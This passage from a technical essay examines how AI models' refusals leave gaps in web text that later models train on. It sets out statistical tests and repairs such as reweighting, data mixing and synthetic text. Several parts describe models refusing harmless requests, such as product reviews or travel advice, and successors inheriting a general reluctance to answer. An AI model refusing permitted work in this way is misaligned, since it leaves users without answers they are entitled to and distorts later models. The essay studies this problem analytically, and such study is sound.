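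*d*² = Σ *nⱼ* (*ȳⱼ* − *μⱼ*)ᵀ *Sⱼ*⁻¹ (*ȳⱼ* − *μⱼ*)

Here *nⱼ* is the number of records in group *j*, *ȳⱼ* lists the averages of the fields observed in that group, and *μⱼ* lists the estimated averages of the same fields across all records. *Sⱼ* measures how much those fields vary and how strongly they are correlated, so dividing by it puts every difference on a common scale.

Suppose a developer logs 1,000 requests for reviews of a product, with the length of each request and a score for how risky the answer makes the product sound. The model refuses 100 requests, so their scores are blank. The refused requests average 56 words and the others 50, which makes the overall average 50.6. If lengths have a standard deviation of 20 words, the formula reduces to

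*d*² = 900 × (0.6/20)² + 100 × (5.4/20)² = 8.1

Under MCAR, a value above 3.84 would occur only 5% of the time, so the analyst can reject MCAR.

The test cannot distinguish data missing at random (MAR) from data missing not at random (MNAR). The value of *d*² would be 8.1 whether the missing scores were similar to those of other requests of the same length or all far higher. If the refused requests had also averaged 50 words, the test would have detected nothing, even if the model had refused only the requests it would have answered by calling the product risky.

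An extension of the test checks whether known characteristics could explain the gaps. In Li's fictional data on 371 people's blood tests, the ordinary test rejected MCAR (*p* = 0.028). Once Li allowed for weight, age and sex, the test no longer found significant evidence of a difference between the groups (*p* = 0.32). For text, the test could allow for the venue or the type of request.

Little's test is suited to logs. It leaves out any record in which every field is missing, and an unwritten page has no record at all, so the test cannot detect unwritten pages from a finished corpus.

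A better test would not remove this limit. Berrett and Samworth (2022) prove in *Optimal nonparametric testing of Missing Completely At Random* that some departures from MCAR cannot be detected by any test. Suppose someone draws numbers from a bell curve centred on zero and hides all the negative ones. The remaining numbers look exactly like a random half of a population that contained no negative numbers.

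They also show that a departure is detectable exactly when the incomplete groups could not all have come from one population. For example, suppose each record contains only two of three measurements, *A*, *B* and *C*. *A* and *B* each have a correlation of 0.71 with *C*, but −0.71 with each other. In a single population, the correlation between *A* and *B* would then have to be at least zero, so the groups must differ. Comparing only the averages could miss this.

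### How cleaning removes the markers

Published refusals are sometimes the only visible sign of a gap, and data cleaning often deletes them. In the earlier example of 1,000 accounts, 450 refusals replaced 450 accounts of risk. Removing the refusals would leave 550 ordinary accounts and no sign that anything was missing.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found refusals in conversations they were building to test how models handle conflicts between values. The model playing the user sometimes asked another model to write a document, such as a student essay, and pasted in its refusal by mistake. The team used Gemini 3.7 Flash to find 1,240 messages contaminated by text like this. They regenerated each message up to three times, which repaired 952 of the affected scenarios, and dropped the other 288.

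This was sensible cleaning for a test set, but the dropped scenarios probably included the documents the model was most reluctant to write. If so, the cleaned set covers those subjects less well, and a reader who had not seen the paper could not tell this from the set itself.

The same paper contains a small but direct example of refusals shaping a dataset. The team excluded values whose opposite a model would probably refuse to demonstrate, having found it difficult to generate data on avoiding extreme risks, such as threats to humanity's existence. The exclusion affected both the training examples and the test conversations. Readers can learn about it from the paper's methods section, but a web corpus has no comparable explanation of what is missing.

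Data cleaning can remove refusals unintentionally. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) discarded any generated document that contained a five-word string found in more than 5% of the documents. "I'm sorry, but I can't" is five words long. The rule would keep refusals that opened this way if they made up 4% of the documents but remove them if they made up 6%, so it would remove the most common refusals.

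Kashif and colleagues tested whether seven automated measures of bias could detect a pattern of refusals after a standard filter had removed the refusals from the text. Some measures found differences in how the models described the two nationalities, but none could detect the difference in refusals, because the responses that contained it were gone.

Restoring the refusals did not solve the problem. One word list scored polite refusals as unbiased, so the bias it measured against North Koreans in the first set fell from 2.16 to 1.95 times the American level. Another measure seemed to register the refusals, but only because it split "can't" in two and counted "can" as a hateful word. Each measure scored one response at a time, but seeing the pattern requires comparing refusal rates across groups.

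Small details of a filter can also change the result. An early version missed 20 of Llama's refusals because they used a curly apostrophe in "can't". Without those refusals, the ratio in the second set would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate before filtering, alongside any measure of the remaining text, and separately counting answers that open with a disclaimer. In the first set, 28 of the 160 answers about Americans opened with one, as did 8 of the 137 about North Koreans, so hedging and refusal affected different groups. A developer cleaning a corpus could likewise record how many refusals they deleted on each subject.

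### A test of the whole chain

A controlled experiment could trace how an earlier model's refusals affect its successor. Researchers would invent 200 harmless products, each with a long manual containing twenty facts that appear nowhere else. They would then prepare two versions of an assistant that both know the manuals and differ only in that one refuses to give details about 100 of the products, chosen at random.

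Paid writers, each randomly assigned to one version, would produce web guides to the products. A writer whose request was refused could search the manual, publish a vaguer guide, paste in the refusal or give up. Researchers would pass the pages through the same filters and add unrelated text from before 2022 until the two corpora were equal in size. They would train several successors from scratch on each corpus, then give them all the same brief post-training without refusals.

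Two further corpora would help to explain any difference:

| Corpus | What comparing it would show |
|---|---|
| 1. Written without refusals | The baseline for the others |
| 2. Written with refusals, which stay in the text | Against 1, the full effect |
| 3. The same as 2, with refusal phrases cleaned out | Against 2, the effect of published refusals |
| 4. The same as 1, with as much product text deleted at random as refusals prevented | Against 3, whether it matters which text is missing |

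The 100 products that both assistants discuss freely would be a control within each corpus. If successors trained on corpus 2 also did worse on these products, something other than missing facts would be involved, such as a general reluctance to answer.

Researchers would measure the model's knowledge by asking it for the twenty facts. They would then ask again with the manual in the prompt to measure any learned habit of refusing or avoiding.

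Researchers could measure confidence by asking the successors how sure they are of each answer. They should also ask questions that mix facts present in the successors' corpus with facts missing from it. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a similar test, in which models received multi-part questions with reference material that covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and a small Llama model did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to stay within the material cut those rates to 0% and 6%, but the Llama model then withheld answers on 7% of the covered parts. Researchers should therefore test the successors with and without such an instruction, because it could hide the effect of the corpus.

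The experiment would need to be large to detect a realistic effect. If successors answer about 60% of questions correctly, researchers would need roughly 1,500 questions per corpus for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at the 5% significance level, and about 38,000 for a one-point difference. The real requirement would be higher than these figures because questions are not all independent and results vary by chance between training runs. Researchers could start with an assistant that always refuses, then lower the refusal rate to 60%, 30% and 3% to see how quickly the effect shrinks.

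No one appears to have run such an experiment. Outsiders could do it with small models and corpora they build themselves, but they could check a commercial corpus for the same pattern only if its developer disclosed enough about it. *What Carries Forward?* notes that Llama 1's documentation named its data sources and their proportions, and that descriptions of later training cannot substitute for this information. The writing stage would be worth running even if there were no budget to train successors, because it would measure how often writers publish material anyway after a model refuses to help with it.

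## Can reweighting or new text repair the gaps?

A developer that finds a gap can give the surviving text more weight in training or add new text. Reweighting takes less work, but it requires knowing how likely each kind of text was to survive, and it cannot restore details that no surviving page contains.

### Why weighting works

Selection multiplies a text's original probability, *p*(*x*), by its chance of reaching the corpus, π(*x*). Inverse-probability weighting counts each copy 1/π(*x*) times, which cancels the selection:

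*p*(*x*)π(*x*) × 1/π(*x*) = *p*(*x*)

To estimate the share of risky accounts, an analyst divides the total weight of the surviving risky accounts by the total weight of all survivors. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the answer, so the analyst only needs to know how likely texts were to survive relative to one another. This helps with a corpus, because nobody knows how many texts there would have been if none had been lost.

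In the missing at random (MAR) version of the 1,000-account example, one in five forum posts survived, along with every news item. Giving each forum post a weight of 5 makes the 80 risky and 20 safe posts count as 400 and 100. Adding the 200 risky and 300 safe news items gives 600 risky accounts out of 1,000, so the risky share rises from 46.7% back to 60%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because 100 posts now do the work of 500. *weightflow* (2026), which describes software for weighting surveys, measures this loss with Kish's effective sample size:

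(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = (100 × 5 + 500 × 1)² / (100 × 25 + 500 × 1) ≈ 333

The 600 weighted texts therefore carry about as much information as 333 unweighted ones. This figure is rough because the formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome (*balance*, 2023), and here the heavily weighted forum posts are also more negative. If the analyst also knows that the two venues started out equal in size, a direct calculation gives about 460.

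Correcting for real refusals would probably take much smaller weights. A subject reduced to 79% of its original coverage needs a weight of 1/0.79, or about 1.27, which reduces precision only slightly.

In pretraining, a developer can give a text a weight of 5 by multiplying the penalty for wrong predictions on it by five or by showing it to the model five times. If the weights are right, the best-scoring model matches *p*(*x*) instead of the selected distribution.

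### When the right weight is unknown

In the missing not at random (MNAR) version, giving the surviving risky accounts a weight of 4 restored the original 60%, but the corpus contains no evidence for choosing 4. A weight of 2 gives 42.9% and a weight of 8 gives 75%, and all three weights fit the surviving text equally well.

Weighting by venue hardly helps. Of the 500 accounts in each venue, 200 survive in the forum and 350 in the news, so the weights are 2.5 and 1.43, and the risky share rises only from 27.3% to 32.1%. A common diagnostic, the R-indicator in *weightflow*, could even make the corpus look fairly sound. It is 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the survival probabilities, and values near 1 suggest a representative sample. The R-indicator is 0.70 when calculated by venue, but 0.27 when calculated with the true probabilities, which depend on the verdict.

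Doubly robust estimation gives the analyst a second chance to get the answer right. It combines a model of survival with a model that predicts the missing outcomes:

estimate = average prediction + (1/*n*) Σ *wᵢ*(*yᵢ* − prediction*ᵢ*)

The average covers all *n* original texts, including the missing ones, so the analyst needs some information about those, such as their venues. The sum covers only the survivors. In the MAR example, suppose the prediction model wrongly gives every account a 46.7% chance of being risky. With the correct weights, the second term adds 13.3 points, bringing the estimate to 60%. If the predictions are right instead (80% for the forum and 40% for the news), they average 60%, and the errors within each venue cancel whatever the weights are.

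The method still assumes that the losses are MAR. In the MNAR example, using venue in both models gives 32.1% again, because both are wrong for the same reason.

Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, show that it can also fail badly under MAR when both models are slightly wrong. They simulated a population with an average score of 210, in which the half that responded averaged only 200. Both models were plausible approximations whose fitted values had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct models. These are the errors over 1,000 samples of 1,000 people each:

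| Method | Median error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 2.80 | 12.10 |
| Averaging within five groups with similar survival probabilities | 2.83 | 3.19 |
| Prediction alone | 1.15 | 1.72 |
| Doubly robust | 5.32 | 157.21 |

A few very large weights caused the worst errors, which is why grouping people helped. Kang and Schafer conclude that, at least in some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one". Their simulation uses one artificial population, but web text would probably produce extreme weights too, since some kinds of page almost never survive.

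### Testing how much the assumption matters

When data are MNAR, an analyst can sometimes use an outside variable, like the record of returned products in the earlier example, to find the weight. *A Semiparametric Model Approach to Data Integration under Missing Not at Random* (2026) treats the missing outcomes as a "tilted" version of the observed ones, in which larger values are more or less common by a factor that an analyst can estimate. This method's conditions are as demanding as those in the returned-products example.

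An analyst who cannot estimate the factor can try several values, which is called sensitivity analysis. *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* does this for HIV tests. It first predicts the missing results as if they were MAR, then shifts the log-odds of a positive result by an amount δ. For the product accounts, this is the same as multiplying the odds that a missing account is risky. If the analyst knows that 450 of the original 1,000 accounts are missing, the results are:

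| Odds of "risky" among missing accounts, relative to survivors | Estimated original risky share |
|---|---|
| The same | 27.3% |
| 2 times | 34.3% |
| 4 times | 42.0% |
| 9.3 times | 50.0% |
| No limit | 60.0% |

The value 9.3 is a tipping point, the size of departure from MAR at which a conclusion changes. With any smaller departure, the analyst would conclude that most of the original accounts called the product safe. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, which deals with patients' reports of their own health, recommends judging a tipping point against the smallest difference that matters in practice. For refusals, the analyst would have to judge whether a model could plausibly suppress risky accounts that selectively. The model in this example did, since every missing account was risky.

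Experts can suggest a realistic range for how much missing values differ from observed ones, but their estimates can be uncertain. In *Assumptions and analysis planning in studies with missing data in multiple variables*, content experts estimated the difference between missing and observed scores for children's behavioural problems. The lower quartile of their estimates was 0.56 and the upper quartile was 4.92, almost nine times as large. The study's conclusion held across that range.

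Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, apply similar reasoning to language models. Weighting can adjust only for differences that a model can observe. It misses facts about the writer that are not in the text, and details in the text that disappear when a program converts it to numbers. The team puts a limit on the damage:

worst-case loss = adjusted loss + ρ*C*ᵧ*C*_D σν

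The loss measures how badly the model performs on the target text, and the adjusted loss is the doubly robust estimate of it. An analyst can use the data to estimate σ, the error in predicting the loss from observed features, and ν, which grows as the weights become more extreme. The other three quantities depend on the omitted variables, so the data don't determine them. *C*ᵧ and *C*_D measure how much those variables would improve predictions of the loss and of the weights, and ρ measures how closely the two improvements are related. The analyst can get a rough idea of these three by hiding a known feature and seeing how much difference it makes.

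Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics problems and altered versions of them. The doubly robust estimate overestimated performance on the altered problems, especially those that needed different reasoning. They also trained small models to rate emotion or detect hate speech. Allowing for some omitted variables improved performance on the target text, but allowing for too many made it worse.

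For a corpus with gaps, one omitted variable would be whether a chatbot refused the writer. The method also needs a sample of text from the target distribution, here the web as it would have been without refusals. Text from before chatbots could serve as that sample for older subjects, but not for recent events.

### Do weights still work in large neural networks?

Even correct weights may have little effect on a neural network that trains for long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favour of either animal. The weights changed the networks' predictions early in training, but after enough passes through the data their effect was usually too small to detect.

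They also removed some of the pictures of one animal. The networks then labelled more test images as the other animal, and weighting the remaining pictures to compensate did not restore the balance.

The likely reason is that a large network can learn to label every training picture correctly. Example weights determine which mistakes count more, so they matter less when the network makes no mistakes on the training pictures. For simpler networks, theory predicts that the final boundary between two classes depends on the positions of the examples nearest to it, not on their weights. L2 regularisation, a standard penalty on large parameter values, restored some of the effect of weighting, but the size of that effect then depended on a setting unrelated to selection.

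Later work has mostly explained the result rather than overturned it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of why the effect of weighting fades. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), those findings suggest that weights can still help when training stops after a limited number of steps.

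Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) show in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* that reweighting helps a network learn rare classes early in training, before the effect fades. They trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without reweighting, the network separated the two common classes by step 40 but took until step 183 to separate the rare ones. With it, the network learned all four at similar rates and had made balanced progress by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training reaches the same end point with or without reweighting.

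Language models probably respond better to weights during pretraining. No model can always predict the next word, because "The battery is" sometimes continues with "safe" and sometimes with "risky", so the weights still affect which probabilities score best. Developers also show a model most of its text only once or a few times, and weights could lose their influence on text that a model sees often enough to memorise. However, large weights can require that much repetition. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most heavily weighted versions needed over 100 passes to settle, whereas such training usually stops after three or four.

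### How often can a developer repeat scarce text?

Developers have commonly avoided repeating a whole corpus more than about four times, because further passes add less and less. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) found that developers can usefully repeat scarce text more times if they mix it with plenty of other text. They did more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. In one set of runs, they combined limited German text with effectively unlimited English, and the best number of repetitions for predicting new German text reached 15 to 20.

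The number of repetitions is

*r* = *h* × total training tokens / unique scarce tokens

where *h* is the share of training devoted to the scarce text. If a developer has 50 million tokens on a subject and gives it 5% of a 10-billion-token run, the model sees each token ten times. Sedova and colleagues estimate that the *r* passes are worth as much as

1 + *r*₁(1 − e^(−(*r* − 1)/*r*₁))

passes through fresh text, where *r*₁ depends on how quickly repetition loses value. If *r*₁ were 15, five passes would be worth 4.5 fresh ones, but 50 would be worth only 15.4. A weight of 5 is therefore realistic, while a weight of 1,000 is not.

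These experiments used small models and measured how well they predicted text, not whether they learned particular facts. Larger models overfitted sooner but still did better than smaller ones. Using a wider selection of text also worked better than heavy repetition. After 30 billion training tokens, the prediction penalty (lower is better) was 2.80 when the scarce text was the top 1% of pages by quality, compared with 2.33 for a much larger set of slightly lower-quality pages.

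Small trials can mislead a developer about how often to repeat scarce text. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) explains that a short trial run repeats this text fewer times than the full run will, so a mixture that looks best in the trial may repeat it too often in the full run. The paper proposes shrinking every source for the trial so that the scarce text repeats as often as it will in the full run.

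### What developers optimise when they mix data

Developers already weight their corpora, but not to undo selection. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for deciding how often to sample each "domain", usually a source such as Wikipedia or a code archive. Some fix the shares before training, and others adjust them as the model learns.

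Temperature sampling raises each domain's share to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. A higher *T* gives small domains more weight. In the MAR example, the forum supplies a sixth of the surviving accounts. With *T* = 3.33, which several multilingual models have used, its share rises to 38% and the risky share to 55%, close to the original 60%. The closeness is a coincidence, because temperature sampling would boost the forum just as much if it had always been this small, and 55% would then be too high.

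More elaborate methods search for the mixture that produces the best model. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), the method behind the open model Olmo 3, trains many small models on different mixtures, fits equations that predict performance from each domain's share, and chooses the mixture with the best predicted results on 52 tests of mathematics, code and common sense. It also limits how often data is repeated. With larger models, reusing parts of earlier mixtures as the data changed improved results by 11.6% over sampling each domain in proportion to its size.

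None of those tests rewards a model for matching what people would have written without refusals. If no test covers firing circuits, the scores give Olmix no basis for restoring text about them. Many other methods judge a mixture by how well a model predicts a validation set, which is text the developer has held back. The survey warns that an unrepresentative validation set can mislead the whole process. Text held back from a corpus with gaps has the same gaps, so a model that reproduces them would score well. Pages written before chatbots, or questions based on reference works, would be a better check.

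Domain weights also cannot correct a skew within a domain. Grouping text by subject instead of source would help, since refusals vary by subject. The survey describes research in which grouping by subject also produced better models. But if models refuse only critical accounts of a protest, sampling more pages about the protest would also repeat the favourable accounts.

Learned weights can also be unstable. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) shows the weights from an earlier method, DoReMi, fluctuating during training instead of settling. Such weights would be a poor estimate of what is missing.

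### Comparing the repairs

The table compares weighting with four other repairs. The entries on cost and bias are judgements based on how each repair works.

| Repair | Which losses it can address | Main costs | New bias it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight or repeat surviving text | MAR, if the developer recorded what the losses depend on | Little money, but less precision and some memorisation | Magnifies the errors and opinions of a few writers |
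| Collect new human text | MAR and MNAR, including details with no surviving copy | Payment, time and fact-checking | Volunteers may be unusual, and some may use the same chatbot |
| Restore archived text | MAR and MNAR, for anything people wrote before the refusals | Licences, scanning and cleaning | Outdated facts and attitudes |
| Generate synthetic text | MAR; MNAR only if the writing model has the missing facts and will state them | Computing and checking | The writing model's mistakes, omissions and style |
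| Record refusals as labelled data | None directly, but it shows where text is missing | Storage, privacy protection and sorting | Requests from people testing the model's limits |

New human text is the strongest repair for MNAR losses if the developer chooses at random whom to ask, because no one then has to guess why the accounts went missing. In the earlier follow-up example, the developer could pay the 45 writers it traced to publish what they had intended to write. It picked one missing writer in ten, so each account would get a weight of 10, and the risky share would return to 60%. The drawback is low precision, since the effective sample size would be only about 198.

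Archives are better for stable facts than for recent events. An old data sheet may still give the right values for a firing circuit, but an archive from 2021 can't describe a protest in 2026. A developer can also license recent pages that its crawler couldn't collect, which would fix a different cause of missing text.

A developer should test for facts as well as fluency, whichever source it uses, because the filtering experiments suggest that a model can regain fluency much sooner than facts.

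Recording refusals makes the other repairs more accurate. A useful record would include the request, its subject, the model version, the rule that led to the refusal, and whether the user later got an answer. Such records would turn some truncated data into censored data, so a developer could estimate weights or bounds for each subject. The records should stay out of the text the successor learns to predict, because it might learn to refuse from them.

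### Why the same refusals cannot fill their own gap

Generating text to fill a gap resembles imputation, in which statisticians replace missing values with predictions. *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* (Seaman, White and colleagues, 2012) explains that imputation is usually more precise than weighting, but an inadequate prediction model can cause considerable bias when a lot of data is missing. The paper recommends considering a combination of imputation for isolated missing values and weighting for large missing blocks. By analogy, a model could safely add a missing definition to a detailed manual, but using it to write every page about a neglected subject would be riskier.

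The simplest kind of imputation replaces each missing value with the average. Hippert-Ferrer and colleagues point out that this ignores relationships between variables. A model that writes the same balanced summary of every product would similarly replace varied opinions with an average. Multiple imputation generates several plausible values to reflect uncertainty, and a developer might likewise ask a model for varied accounts, but varying the wording doesn't supply facts the model never learned.

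The problem is worse if the writing model refuses the same things. Suppose a developer has the 150 risky and 400 safe accounts from the MNAR example and wants a model to write 450 more:

- A model that reproduces the surviving mix writes 27.3% risky accounts, so the overall share stays at 27.3%.
- If it also refuses three quarters of the risky ones, and the developer keeps asking until it has 450 accounts, only 8.6% of the new ones are risky. The overall share falls to 18.9%.
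- If the developer makes 450 requests for risky accounts and the model refuses three quarters of them, it adds about 112. The share rises to about 40%, but the developer had to know what was missing before it could ask.

If the model used to generate new text refuses every request to describe a battery fire, generating more text will not supply a description. A model from another company helps only if its refusals and omissions differ from the first model's.

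A developer could instead generate the new pages with an internal model that lacks those refusals, and put reliable documents in its prompt because removing a refusal does not restore missing knowledge. People would then need to check whether the pages kept the awkward details.

### Repairing accidents and keeping deliberate gaps

A developer may want to keep some gaps, such as missing instructions for making biological weapons. Its target is then everything people would have written except the text it has decided to exclude. Let *c*(*x*) be 0 for excluded text and 1 for everything else. The weight becomes *c*(*x*)/π(*x*), which restores accidental losses and gives excluded text zero weight.

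To apply this, the developer needs a written list of what it intends to exclude, narrow enough for a reviewer to check. It can then use the list to sort its logged refusals. DeepSeek's refusal to give travel advice about the Great Wall would probably count as an accident. A request for a guide to firework displays might be mixed, because a developer could want to exclude the firing values but keep the material on training, licences and safety distances.

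The developer should filter out the excluded material before applying weights, because if a dangerous page remains in the data and its subject gets a weight of 5, the model will train on that page five times. Any new, archived or synthetic text should go through the same filter. The developer also has to watch for the kind of damage to neighbouring subjects that Glarou and Jaggi found. Adding ordinary text on those subjects might repair some of it without restoring the excluded material.

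If a developer leaves a gap deliberately, it could add pages explaining that certain details exist, why it left them out and what is still safe to discuss. These pages might stop a successor from treating the omission as evidence that there is nothing to know. Adding examples of well-behaved AI strongly affected models' behaviour, but these explanations would need to be tested separately.

A test of the repairs should compare successors trained with and without them on three sets of questions. If the repairs work, scores should rise on the accidentally missing subjects and stay low on the excluded ones. The third set would contain harmless questions close to the excluded subjects, to show whether the explanations had made the successor refuse too much.
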